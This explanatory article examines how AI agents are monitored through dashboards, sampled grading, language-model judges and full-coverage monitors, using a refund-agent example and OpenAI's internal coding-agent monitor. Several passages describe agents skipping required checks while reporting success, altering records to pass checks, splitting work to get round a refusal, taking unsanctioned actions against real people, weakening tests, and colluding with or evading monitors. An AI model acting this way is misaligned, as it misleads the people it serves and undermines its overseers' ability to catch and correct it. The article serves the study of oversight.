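# The limits of dashboards, sampling and language-model judges for monitoring AI agents

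## How AI agents are monitored

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each reply, an agent acts on the result of each step and continues until it treats the task as finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process expense claims, and a busy deployment produces far more work than its owners can read. They mostly monitor this work by charting summary figures, inspecting a sample of what the agents did, and having other language models grade it. People who build and study agents disagree about how much these methods reveal, especially about harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

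### One run of a refund agent

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. The agent's four tools let it look up an order, check whether the customer is eligible for a refund, issue the refund, and send the customer a message. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent may refund an order only after the check confirms that the customer is eligible. A run is one attempt at one task, from request to finish.

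A customer writes that a £40 kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, issues the refund and sends a friendly message saying it has reviewed the case and the money is on its way. The agent never runs the eligibility check, which would have come back negative because the return period had ended two weeks earlier.

That is a fault because the agent did something it should not have done. It would be a fault even if the customer had turned out to be eligible, because the next customer who gets the same treatment may not be. LangChain's *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for building and watching agents, makes the same point: an agent that reaches a right answer by a bad route passes the test, then breaks the next time it takes that route.

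The trajectory is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the kettle example, the agent's message and the database agree, since the money did move. Only someone who follows the sequence of tool calls will notice that a step is missing.

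Engineers usually store a trajectory as a trace, which consists of spans. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) defines a span as one timed step of a trace, such as a model call or a tool call. The kettle run is short compared with the runs recorded in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which typically had between tens and a few hundred spans. One representative run had 64.

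### From the log to the dashboard

Logging comes first and keeps the most information, though not all of it. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* requires the log to include the prompts, the responses, the system instructions and the definitions of the agent's tools, and developers who use Google's own agent kit have to turn on recording of message content themselves. Practitioners writing for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software, advise that an agent should never wait for its log to be written. If the trace store is unreachable, they accept losing some records to keep the agent running. They also strip credentials and personal data from tool outputs before storing them. These choices are sensible, but each can make the log slightly less complete.

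Some failures appear in a log as errors. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, print the log of a refund system in which one agent checks the policy and another calls the refund service. The policy agent finds the customer eligible because the product was defective, but returns its answer under field names that the refund service does not expect. The service rejects the request, and the log records an error. The kettle run logged no error because every call in it succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a medical scheduling agent breaks a rule by cancelling a patient's appointment before it has secured a new one, yet all the tools return success codes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request, is no evidence of correctness. It adds that a failure can appear many steps after its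 cause, as when an out-of-date memory record at step 3 produces a failure at step 18.

Counters then reduce the log to numbers, and a dashboard displays them. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* describes a screen with active agents, completion rates, error trends, token use (tokens are the word fragments that model providers bill by) and cost. The screen also shows alerts by severity and lets users open single traces. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, adds average response times and the times that 90% and 99% of requests stay under. Microsoft's *Monitor and analyze AI Agent usage and performance* also puts grades from automatic evaluation next to the technical figures. A typical dashboard looks something like the table below, whose last column shows what the kettle run contributed.

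| Figure | What it summarises | What the kettle run adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Share of the time that the service responds | Nothing unusual |
| Latency | Time taken per request | A fast run, one step short |
| Cost | Tokens and money spent | A slightly cheap run |
| Error rate | Share of calls that fail | No failed calls |
| Completion rate | Share of runs that reach the end | One more completed run |
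| Average judge score | Mean grade over the sampled runs | Nothing, unless the sample includes it |

The faulty run looks normal or better than normal on five of the six lines. The counters are working as designed. AWS's agent-hosting service, according to its documentation, counts each call as one invocation, whatever its size or response status. That count is useful for planning capacity, but it contains no information about what was requested.

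An average completion rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. An agent with a 75% rate might always succeed at three quarters of its tasks and always fail at the rest, or it might succeed at each task three times in four. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents on two benchmarks, distinguishes these cases by giving each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent of the first kind scores 1 on every task, and one of the second kind scores 0.25. An operator could write a rule to handle the first agent's failures, but the second agent could fail at any task.

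### Sampling, judging and the gate

Grading a run with a language model costs money, so operators commonly grade only some runs. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes AWS's evaluation product as "sampling and scoring live traces". About every ten minutes, Google Cloud's monitor draws traces from the log, scores them and sends the scores to the dashboard. The operator sets a sampling percentage, a cap on the number of traces per round and, optionally, filters such as a minimum duration or level of token use. LangChain recommends starting at 10%, which leaves nine runs in ten ungraded in the log. Filters can make a case like the kettle even harder to catch, because a run that skips a step is shorter and uses fewer tokens than a proper one, so a filter for long runs or high token use will pass over it.

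The model that does the grading is the judge, and its written criteria are the rubric. Anthropic's guide, which is mainly about tests before release, gives example checks for a refund agent. A judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Ordinary code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns.

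Nothing on that list requires an eligibility check before the refund. An agent could look up the policy, explain it kindly and issue the refund without ever comparing the customer's order with the policy. Anthropic offers the list only as an illustration, and the missing item would be easy to add, but a designer has to think of it. Designers also have reason to hesitate over such items, since Anthropic warns that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. It generally prefers to grade the result rather than the steps. LangChain partly agrees, but keeps strict ordering for cases where correctness or safety depends on it, as it plainly does for refunds. The judge also needs to see the tool calls, because a judge that receives only the final reply cannot check the agent's claim that it "reviewed the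 case".

The judge gives each run a score, sometimes with a short rationale. Averaging discards the rationales and hides the individual scores. If 99 of 100 sampled runs score 1 and one scores 0, the dashboard displays 0.99.

A gate is the rule that turns scores or checks into a decision to pass a run, block it or escalate it to a person. LangChain suggests sending a run to human review when the judge's score is strongly negative, when the subject is financial, medical or legal, when a user has complained, or when the existing evaluators can't handle the case. It estimates that a person can properly assess 50 to 100 traces an hour, so reading 1,000 a day would take 10 to 20 hours. The CNCF practitioners also learned from experience to have people review flags instead of sessions. Under this arrangement, people normally never read a run that the judge passed.

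Many organisations can observe their agents but don't evaluate them on live traffic. In a survey that LangChain cites, 89% of organisations had some means of observing their agents, while 37% ran such evaluations. LangChain sells tools for this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is wide enough that some bias in the sample would not close it.

### Reviewing a run and stopping an action

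All the monitoring described so far happens after the refund has gone out. If scoring runs every ten minutes, the shop may learn of the mistake quickly, but it will still have to ask for its £40 back. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this kind of after-the-fact review inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. It recommends that they publish what fraction of model outputs they monitor. It identified only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring.

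A check can also run before an action. A few lines of code could block any call to the refund tool unless an earlier step in the run returned a positive eligibility result. To prevent runaway costs, the CNCF practitioners set hard limits on the number of steps, cap the calls to each tool, and block identical consecutive calls. They treat alerts as the second line of defence, since an agent in a tight loop can use up its budget before any alert goes out.

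Wang and colleagues measured how the timing of an intervention affects outcomes. They built 32 small tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they corrupted one decision, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. Every change to an order left a permanent audit record, so the agent could later correct the order but could not undo having changed the wrong one. Without any intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. Repair after a failed final check raised the share of correct end states to 99% but left the share of safe runs at 50%. Interrupting runs as soon as a detector flagged an error with confidence raised the share of safe runs to 87.5%. In the remaining runs, the irreversible harm occurred before the detector's next check. The detector caught all 72 corrupted runs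 and interrupted none of the 24 clean ones, but this result owes much to the setup, since the experimenters had planted exactly one wrong decision in each corrupted run, in small workflows they had designed themselves. The finding about timing depends less on this setup, because correcting an order afterwards does not reverse a payment that has already been sent.

### Counting hits and misses

Four measures describe how well a monitor works. Suppose the shop's judge grades 1,000 runs, and 20 of them contain a refund without an eligibility check.

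| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Faultless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all runs that contain the fault (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless runs that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate (95%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty (16 of 65, or about 25%).

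This judge has respectable recall and few false alarms, but it still sends reviewers three sound runs for every faulty one. Precision depends as much on how common faults are as on the judge. If only 2 runs in 1,000 were faulty, the same judge would have a precision of about 3%. Overall agreement with the truth is a poor substitute for these measures, because at the original 2% fault rate, a judge that passed every run without reading it would be right 98% of the time. The 80% recall applies only to runs that reach the judge, so if the shop grades a random tenth of its runs, it catches about 8% of the faults.

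The shop would know only the bottom row of this table, 65 flags and 935 passes. It could calculate the precision by reading the flagged runs, but to find the four missed faults and calculate the recall, someone would have to read runs that the judge passed. Anthropic lists this problem, the lack of a ground truth for grading, among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems.

### What pursuing an objective adds

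A conventional program that cannot complete a step usually stops with an error, but an agent may try another way to reach its goal. Suppose the eligibility service is down when the kettle customer writes. The agent could wait, or tell the customer to come back tomorrow. It could also issue the refund anyway, grant store credit through a tool intended for apologies, or change the delivery date on the order so that the refund passes a cruder check. The shop's designers may have considered the first two or three options, but they are unlikely to have written a rubric item for the last.

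Agents sometimes take unexpected routes that help the user. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that the test's designers had missed, and got the user a better result. Other cases are plainly harmful. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which some agents, working on a hard puzzle with open internet access, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone. "AI agents explore routes their operators did not intend," the institute writes. Its staff learned of the behaviour from general security monitoring, which picked up unusual network traffic, rather than from any monitor built to watch the test.

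Agents' behavior varies between runs even when they meet no obstacle. Princeton researchers found that agents choose similar types of action each time but are much less consistent in the order they carry them out. An agent may therefore break a rule that depends on order, such as checking before issuing a refund. Incorrect charges and refunds were also the most common kind of violation in the researchers' data.

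### Three kinds of miss

A monitor can miss a fault for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A known fault is one that the rubric covers but the judge misses in a run it grades. For example, the criteria may include an eligibility check, but the judge passes a run in which the agent skipped it. A better judge or better evidence would help. A rare fault is one that the judge might well detect but that doesn't appear in the sample. For example, the agent might refund a customer twice when the payment system stalls mid-call, which happens once in 20,000 runs. Grading more runs would help with a rare fault, but improving the judge would not.

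Novel behaviour is any kind of behaviour that no existing metric, rubric category or test was written to detect, such as the altered delivery date. The shop can grade every run with an excellent judge and still miss it if the judge checks only for what is in the rubric. The categories overlap in practice, since a new kind of behaviour is often rare at first and becomes a known fault once somebody notices and records it.

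People fall into roughly three camps on how much these misses matter and what to do about them. The first holds that sampling and scoring are enough to manage agents well. Kohlmeier (2026), a product manager at Microsoft, takes this view in *Build 2026*, calling it "wasteful" to evaluate every production trace and "risky" to evaluate none. The second wants a strong model to read every run in full, including the written reasoning where it exists. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The third and most sceptical camp holds that a clean monitoring record proves little, however many runs the monitor covers, because a lack of warnings may reflect the monitor's limits as easily as the agent's good conduct.

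## The case for sampling runs and tracking their scores

People who favour sampling mostly want to know how often the agent goes wrong and whether the latest change made it better or worse. They argue that they can judge both about as well from a modest random sample as from reading every run.

Suppose the shop from the kettle example has grown to a million runs a day, and in 2% of them, or 20,000, the agent issues a refund without the eligibility check. A random 1% sample holds 10,000 runs, about 200 of them faulty. With perfect grading, the fault rate in the sample would fall between 1.7% and 2.3% on 19 days out of 20. Grading the other 990,000 runs would give the shop the exact rate, but its response would be the same. It would stop the agent from skipping the check, which would also prevent the fault in runs outside the sample.

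Every run has the same chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it doesn't consistently come out too high or too low. Its margin of error depends on how many runs the shop grades and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they make up. A sample of ten thousand runs would be about as precise if it were drawn from a hundred million.

Human reading is no alternative at this volume. At the reading speed LangChain estimates, a day's million runs would take at least 10,000 hours.

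### What a grade costs

Language-model judges are faster than people, but each grade costs money. The table shows the cost of grading a million runs a day at two prices from Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), $0.42 a grade for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Share of runs graded | Daily cost at $0.42 | Daily cost at $0.04 |
|---|---|---|
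| 100% | $420,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $42,000 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $4,200 | $400 |

The expensive judge costs about $153 million a year to score every run and $1.5 million to score 1% of them, which is reason enough for a shop that sells kettles to use sampling.

The argument for sampling is weaker with the cheaper judge. Grading every run would still cost $40,000 a day, which is a lot for a shop, but a bank whose agents can move large sums might think it reasonable. However, each grade covers only one kind of failure, so checking every run for five kinds would cost $200,000 a day even at the lower price. For a firm with only 1,000 runs a day, sampling would save very little, because the expensive judge could grade them all for $420 and the cheaper one for $40.

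A team with a fixed budget must also choose between more accurate grades and more grades. For $4,200, it can buy 10,000 grades from the expensive judge or 105,000 from the cheap one. If it wants to estimate how often a common fault occurs, 10,000 runs are enough, and it should probably pay for the better judge. It has more reason to use the cheap judge and grade more runs if it is trying to catch individual bad ones.

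Vendors of monitoring tools describe sampling in much the same way. Fiddler recommends it when "evaluation cost or latency, not coverage, is your constraint". Splunk explains that sampling limits only the grading. The shop can therefore still go back to an ungraded run when a customer complains, as long as the log holds the information the shop needs.

### Watching the trend with a fixed judge

Real judges make mistakes, so the share of runs they flag differs from the share that are faulty, even in a perfectly random sample. If r is the judge's recall, f its false-alarm rate and p the true fault rate, then

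flag rate = f + (r − f) × p.

The judge in the earlier example had a recall (r) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5%. If 2% of runs are faulty, it flags 6.5% of runs, more than three times the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend estimating the true rate, p, with a correction that dates from 1978: p = (flag rate − f) / (r − f). Here it gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), which is 2%.

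The values of r and f in the correction have to come from runs that people have labelled. In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. That may be precise enough for an agent that fails a third of the time, but not for one with a fault rate of 2%. If the shop's 5% false-alarm figure came from 100 labelled faultless runs, the corrected fault rate could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 8%, and grading more runs with the judge would not narrow the range. Having people read the flagged runs helps more, because it removes the false alarms directly and leaves only the recall to estimate.

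Someone who only wants to know the direction of change can often skip all this. If r and f stay the same, the flag rate rises whenever the fault rate rises. If a new version of the agent doubles the fault rate to 4%, the judge's flag rate goes from 6.5% to 8%. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large with 10,000 graded runs per version, but it easily could with 1,000. Grafana promotes its evaluation dashboard for finding drops in quality after a prompt change and for comparing versions of an agent.

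The argument is weakest in assuming that r and f stay the same. Say the new version also writes smoother explanations, and the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 3%. The flag rate is then 6.1%, so the dashboard shows a slight improvement even though the number of wrongful refunds has doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this sort of reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and other models judged the answers. One judge's r − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, compared with 0.75 for the shop's judge and 0 for guesswork. When one of the biology comparisons was corrected on the assumption that the judge treated both models alike, the result favoured the weaker model with high confidence. Fiedler advises labelling some outputs from each model before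 trusting a shared correction. Comparing two versions of an agent that differ by a few lines of prompt is probably safer than comparing two unrelated models, so the case for tracking trends is stronger for small changes than when a company replaces the underlying model.

Scores on live traffic can also change because the customers do. A jump in flags after Christmas, for example, may come from harder returns. Anthropic therefore also recommends regression suites, which are fixed sets of tasks that the agent should pass nearly every time, so a falling score indicates that something has broken. Difficult tasks move into the suite once the agent has mastered them. LangChain also adds failures found by sampling production runs, which makes them permanent tests.

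### How practitioners choose which runs to grade

LangChain recommends starting at a 10% sampling rate but offers no experiment to support it. A fixed percentage is an odd rule, since accuracy depends on the number of runs graded. At 10%, a service with a million runs a day would get 100,000 grades, and a service with 200 would get 20. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, openly presents its own advice of this kind as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

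Few practitioners rely on a plain random sample alone. They often use filters to grade a larger share of risky runs, and AWS's *Rule* allows up to five filters. If 5% of the shop's million runs involve a refund, a plain 1% sample would include only 500 of them. The shop could instead grade 5,000 refund runs and 5,000 others. It would learn far more about refunds for the same money, but it would have to weight the results by each group's share of all runs. If 10% of refund runs and 0.5% of the others are faulty, the true overall rate is about 1%, but a simple average over the graded runs would be above 5%.

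Reviewing the runs that users complained about misses problems they don't report, and using a classifier to pick likely failures favours the kinds of problems it can already detect. hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch for this reason.

Fixed checks written in ordinary code can cover every run at almost no cost. Applied to the log, the shop's eligibility rule would find the kettle run, and every run like it, without a judge. This addresses much of the worry about sampling, since an operator who can state a rule exactly seldom needs to sample for breaches of it. The operator can then use the judge for questions that code handles badly, such as whether the agent misled the customer. hamel.dev suggests running cheap checks on everything and an expensive judge on a nightly sample. LangChain goes further and suggests calling the judge only when the fixed checks show a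 drop in quality. That saves more money, but the judge would not run on a day when the agent misled customers without breaking a coded rule.

Practitioners also calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. LangChain tends to start with 20 or more examples, while the advice on hamel.dev is to use 100 to 200 for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 failing examples held back for a final test where possible. The larger number is much better. A judge that catches 40 of 50 labelled faults has a recall between about 67% and 89%. If it catches eight of ten, the range is roughly 49% to 94%, so the judge may catch no more faults than a coin toss would.

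### Where the confidence in judges came from

Much of the early confidence in this method comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, and several language models to pick the better of two answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

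This result was useful in 2023, when developers needed a cheap substitute for human votes on chatbot answers. LangChain still cites the figure of over 80% agreement in 2026, but warns that agreement falls on specialised agent tasks.

Picking the better of two answers is a different task from finding a fault in a trajectory. When a judge compares two answers, one of them is probably better, and a guess will be right half the time. A judge that reads a single run has nothing to compare it with, and the fault may be one missing call among dozens of sound ones. People can also prefer the worse answer. In the kettle case, readers who saw only the replies would probably prefer the agent's warm message about the refund to a correct refusal, and a judge that agreed with them perfectly would make the same mistake.

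Zheng and colleagues also ran a small test in the same paper that is closer to fault-finding. They asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases, even though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. When GPT-4 first worked out its own answer and was given it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Current models are far better at maths, so these figures are out of date, but the test shows that a model can agree closely with human preferences and still be poor at detecting errors. The researchers wrote that their study "largely neglects safety".

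### Microsoft's test of its own judges

*Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026) describes how Microsoft tested the judges it offers to customers. The company generated 600 artificial conversations in which agents answered questions about weather, distances and places using ten map functions. Different instructions made some agents excellent, some average and some bad. Five models from the GPT-4 family then graded the conversations, and Microsoft compared their grades with those of seven human experts.

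The judges were less consistent than the team expected. GPT-4.1 graded the same input 100 times, with the setting that should minimise randomness, and gave it 3 out of 5 40% of the time and 4 the other 60%. Averaging over thousands of runs removes most of this noise, so it matters less for tracking trends than for a gate that acts on one grade of one run. Some judge models were also consistently stricter than others, so an operator who changes the judge midway can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

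On relevance and correct tool use, the leading judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (89% to 93% for pass-or-fail verdicts in general). They did worse at deciding whether the agent had understood and met the user's intent. After Microsoft rewrote the intent evaluator, its agreement with humans rose from 66.0% to 75.7% and its precision rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, but its recall fell from 83.3% to 62.2%.

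kaiqi calls the new version an improvement, which it may well be, but does not specify whether these last two figures count passes or failures as the positive cases. If failures, the new evaluator misses 38% of them where the old one missed 17%. If passes, the figures are good news for anyone hunting faults, because under 10% of the runs it passes are ones the experts would have failed, down from 38%. An operator would need to know which before using the evaluator to catch bad runs.

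The study gives reasonable support to kaiqi's conclusion that companies can trust judges for the right metrics and with the right calibration. It has little bearing on harm, because the agents answered harmless questions about maps and Microsoft deliberately kept harmful and sensitive content out of the data.

### Managing quality and ruling out harm

The case for sampling is strong if the aim is limited to tracking common faults. A company that grades a random sample of runs with a calibrated judge can estimate how often these faults occur, notice when a new version makes them more frequent, and decide which to fix first. This costs about a hundredth as much as grading every run, and a fault missed today will turn up in tomorrow's sample if it is common enough to affect the average score.

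Sampling runs and tracking their scores can still miss rare harm, as careful advocates acknowledge. hamel.dev lists missing rare cases as the main limitation of a small random batch, and Anthropic recommends combining automated tests with production monitoring and weekly reading of transcripts because no single layer catches every problem. A fault that occurs once in the shop's million daily runs has a 1% chance of landing in that day's sample. Even if it does, it barely moves the average. If an agent halved its rate of wrongful refunds but deleted a customer's entire account history once a month, the trend line would still show steady improvement.

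## The case for having a strong model read every run

If the shop's agent deletes one customer's account history a month, the fault occurs about once in 30 million runs. A random 1% sample would include such a run about once every eight years. A judge that read every run and detected the fault four times in five would very probably find a case within two months.

Supporters of full coverage therefore see sampling as a weakness that a company can pay to remove. Grading all runs instead of 1% catches a hundred times as many faults, while raising recall from 80% to 100% catches only 25% more. A company that wants to find individual harmful acts should probably pay for coverage first.

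If the shop used its present judge on every run, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 49,000 faultless runs flagged a day. People would need at least 490 hours to review each day's false alarms at the reading speed LangChain estimates. Full coverage is useful only if the monitor raises few enough alarms for people to review, which is one reason to want a strong model.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

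OpenAI's system monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind safeguards and sometimes try to change that code, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), so a missed fault could do serious harm.

In March 2026 the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. After each session ended, it checked the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's written reasoning for anything that conflicted with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. It assigned each suspicious case a category and a severity, and serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That is too late to stop an action, though faster reviews could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

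Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or at most one for every 10,000 trajectories. On the same traffic, the shop's judge would have raised at least half a million false alarms. OpenAI's figures show that people can keep up with the alerts from a monitor that reads nearly everything, but they are weaker evidence that the monitor is accurate, because a monitor that missed most faults would also raise few alerts.

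One of the cases it found shows why a monitor should read whole runs. After the system refused an agent access to something, the agent tried several ways round the restriction, dividing the work so that no single step looked obviously wrong. It eventually used a permitted approach. A judge that graded each step separately might have passed them all. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

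In March, less than 0.1% of the coding traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. That could still be tens of thousands of runs, and they may differ from the runs the monitor read because they came mainly from bespoke or local setups. Two researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the system as it stood in July, with access to OpenAI's code and staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but that only 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from the company's strongest models was (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

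OpenAI has since relied more on monitoring. In a July 2026 statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI said that monitored internal use of a long-running model had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2026, describes monitoring training and deployment as a way to learn how its models behave, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

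Having a strong model read 20 million runs once would cost $8.4 million at the $0.42 a grade that Apollo Research reported for an expensive judge. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays less, but thezvi reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it shifted "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems. A company whose agents can alter its safeguards has good reason to pay to have every run read. The shop might do better to read every refund in full and sample the rest.

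### What the employee reports can show

The main evidence for the monitor's recall is a comparison with reports from OpenAI's staff. The monitor flagged every worrying interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, along with others that people might never have noticed. This is encouraging, since a monitor should at least catch what busy engineers notice in passing.

Employees report the faults they notice, which are probably also easier for a monitor to detect, so their reports aren't a random sample of all faults. Suppose the agents commit 100 faults, of which 60 are conspicuous, such as deleting a file that someone needs, and 40 are subtle, such as weakening a test that nobody will look at for months.

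| | Conspicuous faults | Subtle faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed by agents | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reported by employees | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Missed by both | 0 | 36 | 36 |

In this invented case, the monitor flags all ten faults that employees reported and 54 others, which matches the pattern OpenAI described. But its recall is only 64%, because it misses another 36 faults. Those 36 appear on neither list, so comparing the lists won't reveal them. More employee reports wouldn't help either if employees kept noticing only conspicuous faults.

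The number of reports would matter even if employees noticed faults at random, and IT Brief UK does not give it. A monitor with a recall of 74% would flag all of ten randomly chosen faults about one time in twenty. To rule out a recall below 97% with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need about 100 reported faults, and the monitor would have to have flagged every one.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many faults the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic. It had also tested the monitor on an agent that tried to sabotage code changes, and the monitor performed perfectly. A test like this measures recall because the experimenters know where the sabotage is, but only for the kinds of sabotage they thought to include. OpenAI also noted that the test was easier for the monitor than real deployment in several ways.

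OpenAI has since broadened its checks. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Audits come closest to filling the gap in the table if they include runs that the monitor passed and no employee complained about. A thorough investigator who reviewed a random sample of those runs could find subtle faults that the monitor and employees had missed, although a small sample would seldom contain a rare fault.

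### A model that watches its own kind

Critics object to OpenAI using its latest model to check agents built on the same or closely related models. If an agent writes insecure code because it doesn't recognise the weakness, a monitor built on the same model may not recognise it either. The critics also point out that monitoring is meant to avoid having to trust the models, and they worry that a scheming model might collude with a copy of itself by not reporting it.

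One of the system's developers at OpenAI agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but argued that the strongest model was still, on balance, the best main monitor. The developer added that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was also a fixation on completing the task, or on seeming to complete it. An agent with that fault has no obvious reason to protect other agents, and a monitor with the same fault would fixate on its own task, which is to find problems.

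That is a reasonable answer to the worry about collusion, at least for the models of early 2026, but it is partly circular because much of the evidence that the agents were not scheming came from the monitor whose honesty is in question. The observation about motives also does little to address the worry about blind spots, since a monitor can miss a fault without any motive to hide it.

Using several monitors should help with both problems, but how much depends on whether they miss the same faults. Two monitors that each catch 80% of faults will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but still only 80% if they miss exactly the same ones. An older model may notice different things because its training differed. A small model that learned by imitating a larger one is a less promising choice, since it may have picked up the larger model's weaknesses. Researchers can measure how closely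 monitors' errors coincide, and without that measurement it is hard to tell how much protection a given number of monitors provides.

Adding a second monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and people review whatever either one flags, the combined rate could approach 10%. Requiring both to agree would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss the faults that only one of them flagged, which were the reason for adding a second monitor.

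Another critic argued that employee reports are a low bar, and asked how the monitor would cope with attacks designed to evade it. The developer replied that an agent would first have to plan such an attack, and that a monitor should be able to see the planning because current models seemed to have little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. The developer also called red-teaming a high priority. The reply is persuasive only while agents write out their intentions in their reasoning, and much of the case for reading every run depends on the same condition.

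### Dependence on legible and honest reasoning

Written reasoning is most useful when an action has both an innocent and a harmful explanation. Suppose the refund agent changes the delivery date on the kettle order. A monitor that saw only the tool call would have little reason to flag it, since the agent might be correcting a clerical error. But if the agent writes in its reasoning that a later date will bring the order within the return window, the monitor can recognise the fault even though nobody wrote a rule about delivery dates.

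In its December 2025 study, OpenAI measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers made a controlled change to the task, such as adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the model. In others, they compared the monitor's account of how the model solved a problem with the few possible ways to solve it, or asked the monitor to predict something they could check independently, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding test. They scored monitors by multiplying recall by specificity. The shop's judge would score 0.76 on this measure, and a judge that passed everything would score zero.

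Monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Larger and more capable models generally made better monitors. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could see the reasoning. These results support using a strong model and giving it the whole trajectory. However, they come from artificial tests of models that OpenAI has since replaced, such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

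Even on those models, the reasoning contained very little that monitors could use on one task about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI also tried asking models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy". Reading the reasoning behind the replies improved detection more than reading the replies alone, so a company that only asks its agents what they did will learn less than one that also reads the reasoning behind their answers.

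The reasoning also leaves out part of the computation behind a model's decisions and may not be faithful to the rest, as *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study, acknowledges. The paper adds that any partial view of an agent has the same problem, including a selection of its actions. That is a fair defence of using the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looks innocent does not prove that the agent did nothing wrong.

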